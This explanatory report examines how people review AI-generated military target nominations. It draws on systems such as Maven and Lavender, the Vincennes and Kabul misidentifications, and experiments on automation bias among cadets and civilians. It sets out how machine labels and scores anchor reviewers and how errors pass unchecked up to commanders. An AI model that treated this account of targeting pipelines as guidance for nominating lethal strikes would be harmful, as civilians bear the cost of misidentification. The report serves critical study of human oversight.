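# Human review of AI-generated targets: bias, emotion, moral judgement and uncertainty

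## What does a person check when a machine proposes a target?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations. Armed forces use these systems to move supplies, plan campaigns and, increasingly, find people, vehicles and buildings that they might attack. A target nomination is a proposal to consider a specific person, object or place for attack. Software can now produce thousands of nominations, but official policy still requires a person to review a nomination before a strike. This requirement formally distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them.

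Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the US military's main targeting software grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. A senior Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported for CNN that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such assurances are less comforting than they seem. These systems, they write, already shape which targets a force identifies, selects and nominates, and so can narrow the human decision before anyone makes it. The value of that decision depends on what information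 reviewers have and what more they can find out.

### The systems and what they put on the screen

Public knowledge of these systems is uneven and comes from company demonstrations, official remarks and leaks. The best documented is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes models that find possible targets in drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each. When the user picks one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. One American command fed its version from 179 separate data sources in 2024, far more than any reviewer could go through by hand. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a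 Reuters report published by Newsmax. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's own version became fully operational in June 2026.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) is the fullest inventory of the Israeli and Ukrainian systems. Israel's Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender reportedly gives each resident of Gaza a number from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That account comes from journalists at +972 Magazine. The Israeli military contests it, saying that both systems help analysts cross-reference intelligence and that human analysts identify the targets. Ukraine's Delta gives commanders a live map with intelligence about enemy positions, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found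 little public information on how often commanders use it or with what results.

These outputs call for different checks. A live map or a labelled box describes what the sensors have picked up, so a reviewer can compare it with other pictures of the same place. A score like Lavender's is a prediction about a person, and a reviewer can check it only against the evidence that went into it. A ranked list of weapons is advice about what to do, so the reviewer has to consider options missing from the list, including not attacking.

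### From a sensor to a folder

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a repair yard for farm machinery on the edge of a town near the front. A computer-vision model draws a box around a long vehicle under netting and labels it "rocket launcher, 0.84". An intelligence analyst sees this first and has to decide whether the object is a launcher. A truck-mounted drilling rig looks much the same from above, so the analyst checks when the drone took the pictures and looks for a second angle or a radar image. The analyst also examines the area outside the box, because the model marks only the kinds of object its developers trained it to find. The 0.84 is the model's score for the match, which may not equal the probability that a launcher is there.

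The next piece of evidence is an intercepted text message from a phone in the yard, machine-translated as "the tubes come tonight". The analyst does not speak the dialect, in which the same word can mean irrigation pipe. The reviewer has to decide whether the message can wait for someone who reads the language. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike written to explain the technology, describes the same problem. Its duty translator is away, and the analyst has to trust the software.

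The system then matches the phone to the yard's owner and gives him a score of 76 out of 100 for membership of the opposing force. It proposes anyone who scores above 70 as a target. The score measures how closely his calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known members. But a mechanic who repairs everybody's trucks will have called some fighters and driven past their base. The analyst needs to know what went into the score, and whether someone living and working normally in that town would get the same one.

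An analyst reviewing a proposed target cannot correct some of the decisions behind it. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into stages, most of which come before anyone looks at a screen. By then, people have decided which class of people counts as a lawful target, how to sort people into that class, and which features to sort by. If the features are bad, such as calls to fighters in a town where most people have relatives in the militia, examining one person more closely will not fix them. Nor will it fix the threshold. Lowering that from 70 to 60 would turn more residents into proposed targets without any new facts about them.

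Wolf also points out that this way of working adds a step. Soldiers who meet an armed man at a checkpoint only have to judge whether he is a fighter or a civilian, and soldiers hunting a named commander only have to confirm that they have found him. Using a system that picks people out of a database requires judging both that a phone's owner is a fighter and, later, that the man carrying the phone is its owner and not, for example, a brother who borrowed it.

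All this material goes into a target folder, the electronic file that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on one possible target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* lists the minimum contents as identification, location, function, significance and a description. Function is the difficult entry for the yard, because the reviewer has to write down what the place does for the enemy, and a box around a vehicle is weak evidence of that.

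### From the folder to an approval

*JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint targeting manual, describes what happens next. The intelligence staff can ask outside agencies to vet the target, which means checking again whether it is what the folder claims. Vetting is optional, and the manual reserves it for targets with a high risk of being wrongly described or with a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Someone therefore has to suspect that the yard is a doubtful case before the agencies check it, and a confident label makes that suspicion less likely. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' answer.

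A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The reviewer must check whether the yard or anything beside it is on that list, and whether the list is up to date. If the yard passes, the targeting officer can propose it for a strike in a particular period, a step the manual also calls nomination. The yard then competes for a place on a ranked list that the commander or a delegate approves.

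Before a strike, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. For the yard, the software estimates two civilian casualties at night and eleven at midday. A reviewer checks the inputs to these estimates, including whether the population data include the family that moved in above the workshop last month and whether anyone has confirmed that the yard empties at night. Under *JP 3-60*, cases above a set level of concern go to the defense secretary or the president.

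The legal adviser reviews the choice of target and weapon and advises the commander, who decides and carries the responsibility. NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. That assessment covers a few duties, each of which requires answering a question about the yard.

Distinction means that a force may attack only military targets. If a machine proposes a yard as a target, the reviewer checks whether there is a launcher in it and whether the owner is a fighter or a civilian. A yard that repairs both tractors and launchers is what NATO calls a dual-use facility, and whether it is a lawful target depends on the facts at the time.

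Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and to limit the harm to civilians. The staff therefore have to consider what else they could check before striking and what they might lose by waiting. Another drone pass takes an hour, and waiting for the translator might mean losing the launcher. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads it as weighing the civilians a check would spare against the military disadvantage of making the check. Wolf also argues that the duty applies to the earlier choice of method and features, so a force cannot fulfil it just by checking the screen carefully before a strike.

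Under the proportionality rule, an attacker must not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A reviewer might have to judge, for example, whether destroying one launcher is worth the risk to eleven people at midday, or to two at night. Software can supply the casualty figures but cannot settle whether the harm would be excessive, and *JP 3-60* rules out deciding on a quantified casualty estimate alone.

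The reviewer also checks whether, after all the other checks, they still doubt that the owner is a fighter. Under Article 50 of the same treaty, which Lawfare quotes, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* records that the Pentagon revised its own manual on this point in July 2023. How much certainty overcomes the presumption remains in dispute, and Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* reports military lawyers' complaints about it. A score of 76 with a cut-off at 70 shows only that the owner scored above a threshold that somebody chose.

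The staff have so far put the yard through the slower process. If a drone had spotted the vehicle pulling out onto the road, they could have treated it as a dynamic target, for which *JP 3-60* allows a less detailed description before the attack, though the legal questions would be the same.

### How an early mistake reaches the commander

The commander will probably never watch the drone footage. Targeting staff condense long folders into short briefs for the people who plan and approve strikes, and the brief on the yard might read: "Rocket launcher site. Owner a member of the opposing force. Expected civilian casualties: two." The evidence behind each statement is less certain than the brief suggests. The launcher was a box with a score of 0.84, the owner's membership was a score of 76, and the casualty estimate depends on a night strike and old population data. Once the analyst pressed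 "confirm", the guess became an entry in a file, and the entry doesn't show whether it came from a guess or from something a person saw.

Everyone later in the process then relies on that identification, however carefully they do their own work. The weapons specialist works out how to destroy a launcher, having left it to someone else to check that it is one. The lawyer weighs two civilian lives against the military value of a launcher, but if the vehicle is a drilling rig, it has no military value and the comparison is useless. The evidence can also become circular. Suppose the owner's score went up because his phone was at a suspected launcher site, and the yard rose in the ranking because its owner scored 76. A later reviewer sees two findings that agree, although one was partly based on the other. Such chains may already exist. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an Israeli tracking tool,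 Where's Daddy, that appears to work from target lists other systems generated.

Targets can be misidentified without AI. Wolf cites NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a plain case of mistaken identity. NATO had mistaken the embassy for a different building and had not judged an embassy to be a lawful target. Even the most careful legal review of the intended building could not have caught that mistake.

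Mistakes can still be corrected late, but it is harder. *JP 3-60* gives the intelligence agencies a chance to raise concerns again, especially if much time has passed since validation. It also cautions commanders that removing a single target can make a whole list ineffective, which is a reason to leave doubtful targets on the list. Gary Corn, a former senior Pentagon lawyer whom Lyngaas interviewed, said the test after a bad strike is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A commander who has read only the brief would struggle to answer that question.

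### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so approving a sound recommendation from a reliable system is not automation bias. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst can see that a truck is carrying drill pipe but still confirms the label "rocket launcher". An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software marks no protected building near a yard, and nobody notices the clinic that recently opened across the road. Omission errors are harder to guard against in review because there is no item on the screen to approve or reject.

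People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. An analyst who once saw the model mistake a crane for a launcher might then reject all its launcher detections and identify launchers by eye, despite making more mistakes that way. As a result, a real launcher may go on firing, or a strike may hit a place the software had correctly left unmarked.

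Nobody can tell from an approval rate alone how carefully a reviewer is checking. A reviewer who confirms 95 nominations out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 95 times in 100. To know which, someone has to find out what each target actually was.

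## How do people misjudge targets without a machine's advice?

People misjudged targets long before software proposed any, and a fair assessment of machine-assisted review has to start with how they did so. The public record doesn't give an error rate because it consists largely of investigations into strikes that went wrong, with little about the targets people judged correctly. But it does show, sometimes minute by minute, how a wrong belief about a target forms and why the people involved fail to correct it.

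### How a belief shapes the evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret evidence so that it fits. It could affect an analyst watching the repair yard even without any software. Someone fired rockets from that side of town last night, and the analyst suspects the yard, so he looks for a long vehicle, men working after dark and fresh tracks to the road. He finds all three, but they are weak evidence because a yard that fixes drilling rigs would have them too. When the message about "tubes" arrives, he picks the meaning that fits his suspicion. Two children then cross the yard, which ought to count against his theory, but he decides that the rocket crew is using them as cover. By evening he has five observations that he thinks support his theory, and he is much surer of it than he was in the morning, although an innocent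 yard would have produced the same footage.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first number or label one saw. Suppose an informant reports twenty fighters in a farmhouse, and drone footage later shows one cooking fire and five men. A planner who starts at twenty lowers the estimate only until it seems believable, perhaps to twelve. A colleague who saw only the footage would say five or six. The difference matters for proportionality, because killing twelve fighters may seem to justify civilian deaths that killing five would not.

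Framing is the effect of wording on a choice when the facts stay the same. A brief can give a nine-in-ten chance that a house is empty, or a one-in-ten chance that a family is at home. The first wording draws a commander's attention to the clear shot and the second to the family, so the same commander might approve the strike after reading one and refuse it after reading the other. Similarly, a doubtful target is approved if the staff ask whether there is any reason not to strike, but not if they ask whether anyone has shown that it is a launcher.

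The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen argue that people care intensely about a single life at risk but grow numb as the number rises, so the same life feels less worth protecting when it is one of many. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises their argument.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, recorded sensor data on tape, so investigators could compare it with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Few targeting errors come with data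 this detailed, although the report is the American military's account of its own ship and was written without the airliner's flight recorder.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft or vessels, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ship.

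An operator labelled the new radar track "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor's display showed a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. (A transponder is a radio device that answers a query with a code.) The airliner never sent that code. The supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, but his code reader kept querying the area around the airfield unless he moved it by hand, and it may well have picked up a military aircraft parked there. He reported a possible F-14, and another crew member put an "F-14" tag on the large screen in front of the captain.

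Aegis meanwhile recorded a plane climbing steadily past 7,000, 9,000 and 11,000 feet and sending a single code of the type airliners use. One officer noticed the climb, jumped up and called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who followed the air tracks, was convinced the plane was an F-14, and in the last minute or so he reported that it was descending and speeding up. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on as fact. His own console would have shown him the altitude rising, but he trusted his colleagues and said he "had no reason to doubt them".

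Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to support the identification. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information until it fits. Stress made this more likely and harder to catch. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots with a jammed gun, books and loose equipment were falling off the consoles, and the captain was concentrating on the gunboats.

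The inquiry also allows a more mundane explanation. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's range, which really was falling from eleven miles to ten to nine, and he or his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. In that case, expectation would explain the failure to question the mistake more than the mistake itself. Three others on watch supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached their view independently. The crew's memories were not a reliable check either. Several recalled the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the hit, and one said he could not get the figure out of his mind. According to the tapes, the aircraft passed that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell towards the sea.

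A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and followed the same aircraft. One of its crew took it for a pilgrim flight. Its captain judged it no threat to his ship because of its course, the lack of fighter emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody was shooting at the Sides and the plane wasn't heading for it. But people with much the same radar picture and a different idea of what was going on reached a different conclusion.

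### Did the machine get it right?

Later accounts of the Vincennes often describe a correct machine and a mistaken crew. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, from leaks of Fogarty's findings, that the operators had been blamed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) goes further, stating that Aegis had identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off.

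They are right that Aegis showed the plane climbing, but wrong that it identified the plane as an airliner. The track's label in the system was "unknown-assumed enemy" and later F-14, never "airliner". Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The plane was sending a civilian transponder code, but any aircraft can send one, and Iranian military planes had done so before. Aegis therefore held accurate evidence that should have raised serious doubts, but a person still had to work out from it that the plane was an airliner.

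The equipment also made the mistake easier. Besides the trouble with the code reader, the large screen could not show altitude in real time, so the captain relied on what people told him about the climb.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 report, the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the label an operator gave the aircraft as it left the coast contributed more to the shootdown than the mistakes that followed.

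### Kabul, 2021

People make the same kind of mistake even when they have hours to decide, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. On 29 August 2021 an American team in Qatar followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours and then destroyed it with a drone strike. Three days earlier an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans, and the team was looking for the next attacker. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the team wrongly identified the driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, as a potential threat. He worked for an American humanitarian organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

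Ahmadi spent the day running errands. Security-camera footage that The New York Times later obtained shows him and his colleagues filling containers with water. The military had suspected that he was loading explosives. From the air, a man who drives between addresses and puts heavy containers in his car could be an aid worker or a bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a series of assumptions that the team made over those eight hours. After the first assumption, they could interpret more of what they saw to fit it, and watching for longer did not force them to go back and test it.

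Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike, including 22 who had taken part in it directly. In Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he attributes the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". One of the errors was failing to notice a child just before the strike. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

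The full report is classified, so outsiders can't trace which observation the strike team misread first, or who might have corrected it. The Intercept (2021) took a harsher view and argued that the evidence behind such strikes is often extremely thin. That would be a different failing from bias, because a team can reason quite well from very little evidence and still kill the wrong man. Hindsight may also have influenced the finding, since Said's team worked from the same intelligence as the strike team but knew who had died. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) points out that the law requires investigators to consider only what was available at the time. That is hard to do once the outcome is known. Confirmation bias is a plausible diagnosis in this case because the strike team's belief went unshaken for eight hours, although it is an easy diagnosis to make of anyone whose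 belief proved false.

### How many civilian deaths are too many?

Investigators could eventually establish that the Airbus was an airliner and that Ahmadi was an aid worker, but a judgement about proportionality can't be checked in the same way. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested whether experts at least agree with one another. *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives the detailed figures.

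The researchers recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two possible attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions made clear that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, which left only proportionality to judge. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then said how many civilian deaths would be permissible. They could answer none, almost any number, or a specific maximum, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

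Academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle implies. But the numbers they gave varied widely.

| Target | Group | Median maximum of civilian deaths | Range of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 |
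| Headquarters | Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Air base | Academics | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Air base | Officers | 50 | 20 to 100 |

The table covers only those who named a number, which for the headquarters was 66 academics and 99 officers. It also leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the answers, which included a few enormous figures. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers. American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than those from other countries, and they disagreed more among themselves.

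To test for anchoring, the researchers first asked some participants whether the attack was permissible if it might kill 30 civilians, and then asked for their own limit. The figure influenced the academics and the public, although it had no bearing on where the limit should lie. The researchers found no such effect among the officers, which is mildly reassuring, but the officers' answers varied so widely that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

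Not everyone sees the disagreement as a failure. Amichai Cohen, commenting on the results, argues that the law was never meant to produce an exact number, and that civilians get their real protection from the duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully and give warning. Another commentator, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer, attributes part of the disagreement to different moral convictions and different guesses about what destroying the headquarters would achieve. Both points are fair, but neither helps a reviewer who has to approve or reject a strike. Two conscientious officers can read the same accurate file and disagree about whether the strike is lawful, so nobody can score a reviewer's proportionality judgements, or a machine's, against a correct answer. The researchers do think experts agree about extreme cases, which leaves the proportionality rule some force.

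### What a machine's label changes

The reviewer usually sees the machine's assessment first, and it influences everything that follows. An analyst who starts with only a picture of the yard has to work out whether the vehicle is a drilling rig, a crane or a launcher. If the picture comes with the label "rocket launcher, 0.84", the analyst instead looks for the features of a launcher to confirm it. The score can act as an anchor, so an analyst with doubts might only come down to 0.7 when the picture alone would have suggested even odds. Analysts may also be tempted to count the label as a second opinion, although it came from the same image they are looking at.

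People can also create first impressions for others, as the operator did by labelling the airliner an assumed enemy. Software can do this for every object on the screen before anyone has formed their own view. The Vincennes and Kabul cases cannot show how far military reviewers defer to such labels, so that question needs experiments with machine advice.

Software might have prevented some of these mistakes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the data in Aegis alone. The radar's altitude readings did not depend on anyone's warnings about the holiday weekend. A simple program that compared the crew's reports with those readings could have raised an alarm when someone described a climbing aircraft as descending. Crowe recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. In Kabul, software that marked every person near the car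 might have picked out the child. Humans can also correct machines. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who goes back to the video and sees no weapon.

A machine's evidence can correct a false belief only if it is independent of that belief and someone looks at it. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser never looked at the correct altitude, and the "F-14" on the large screen was the crew's own conclusion, displayed among the radar tracks.

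## Do military reviewers defer to the machine or distrust it?

Experiments can measure what the records of real strikes leave out, because researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's and let them change their minds. The researchers also know who was right, because they chose the pictures. Several teams have now tested cadets and serving soldiers as well as civilians, and their main results look hard to reconcile. In one American experiment, people usually gave up their own judgement when a robot contradicted it. Cadets at West Point rarely did, Australian cadets seemed to ignore the machine, and Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a human analyst rather than a machine.

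### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Each person looked at a series of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each one was friendly or hostile. The researchers then showed a second identification, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the person could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

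"Bending the Automation Bias Curve" predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall somewhere in between. Those with a little knowledge would feel that they understood AI without knowing enough to see where it fails. The results broadly matched the prediction. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, and it levelled off among those with the most. Psychologists call the general pattern, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject, the Dunning-Kruger effect.

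The survey can't show that a course on AI would move military reviewers past the dangerous part of the curve, because nobody assigned people to learn about AI, and those who had learned about it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The survey also tested civilians. Horowitz and Kahn defended that choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else.

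Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption by giving future officers the same task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part. The course director had invited 529 from a compulsory class. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had gone to university. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, half of them easy and half hard. In the hardest rounds, one of the aircraft's three identifying features was hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. The researchers therefore counted mistakes only in the easy rounds.

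| Easy rounds with advice from an AI | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The paper gives two pairs of percentages for this because it divides by two different totals. The first pair, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, is the share of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The second pair, 8.3% and 18.2%, covers only the rounds with wrong advice. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that here also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The AI was wrong about half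 the time, so leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles the rates. The second pair is the better measure of how often bad advice misleads people.

Even the higher pair understates how often people who had the right answer switched to a wrong one. It includes people who had already chosen wrong, and they had no reason to switch when wrong advice agreed with them. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If both groups did about as well in the easy rounds, the cadets gave up a right answer roughly one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians roughly one time in three. These rough estimates make it possible to compare the West Point results with those of other experiments.

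The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they report 516 of them. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there were only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. A cadet who then sensibly kept the answer would have been counted as rejecting good advice. If that happened, 45% is far too high as a measure of algorithm aversion, and the paper's finding that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups doesn't follow. The count also can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

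The researchers think the cadets may have done better with wrong advice because of their military training and because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, though they accept that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Thirty-three of the 236 got both questions right in a short quiz, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey. But in the regression, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This result doesn't fit well with the training explanation or the curve, although a model that tests for a steady rise or fall could miss a curve.

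Skill at the task may matter more. With only two possible answers, the civilians' 52% is little better than guessing, so many of them had no firm judgement of their own to defend. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. Of the cadets, 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets all came from one American academy, and they answered three years later, when AI tools had become far more common.

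The cadets trusted AI selectively. They found it more exciting than the civilians did but worried more about its dangers, and more of them disagreed than agreed that it is generally more accurate than people. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This is a good habit in a reviewer if the information about testing is true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

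### A label already on the picture

The West Point cadets committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, but a reviewer at a targeting screen usually sees the label and the picture together. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this second arrangement on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. In twelve clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger came into view and took out either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets were to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of real image-recognition software, which were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and other clips had no labels.

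The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the experiment, reports that the first 54 cadets saw clear clips. The researchers suspected that these clips were so easy to judge that nobody needed a label, so they showed darkened, blurred versions to 27 other cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

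Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the labels could have had a moderate effect that the researchers couldn't detect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. It would be odd if wrong labels helped people, and the difference may well be due to chance, but it gives an idea of how much the estimates could vary. About 38% of the cadets said that correct labels had helped them with the blurred clips, compared with 29% for the clear ones.

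Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. The researchers had also warned them that the labels could be wrong. The cadets' distrust was not algorithm aversion, because the software was wrong about as often as it was right, and a gunner with a clear view did well to ignore it.

More worryingly, when the stranger produced an unusually shaped camera, the estimated chance of a correct decision was only 32% in the clear clips and 20% in the blurred ones, so most cadets fired at a person holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger. They report that, with clear clips, cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. But those percentages are inconsistent with the camera results. They make sense if they mean that 96% of the decisions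 to hold fire were right and 69% of the decisions to shoot were. On that reading, the cadets were too ready to fire, and about three in ten of their shots were at someone unarmed.

A correct label might have prevented some of those shots, but labels hardly changed the outcome in the statistical models. However, these estimate the effect of labels across all the clips and don't test whether it was different for the camera clips. If cadets did disregard correct labels on the camera clips, their distrust didn't protect the person in the clip.

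### When there is nothing left to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a task that gave people almost no way to check the machine's advice. In their first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

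When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 54% of their final answers were right. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. A second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, used virtual robots that varied in how human they looked. People again changed their answers in most cases when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

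Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike. In interviews afterwards, participants indicated that they had taken the decisions seriously, according to UC Merced's *Study*, the university's own account. They gave way to the robot more readily when their first answer had been wrong, and less readily when giving way meant relabelling civilians as enemies. Doubt played a large part. People who gave way had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held out. People who thought the robot was intelligent also gave way more often.

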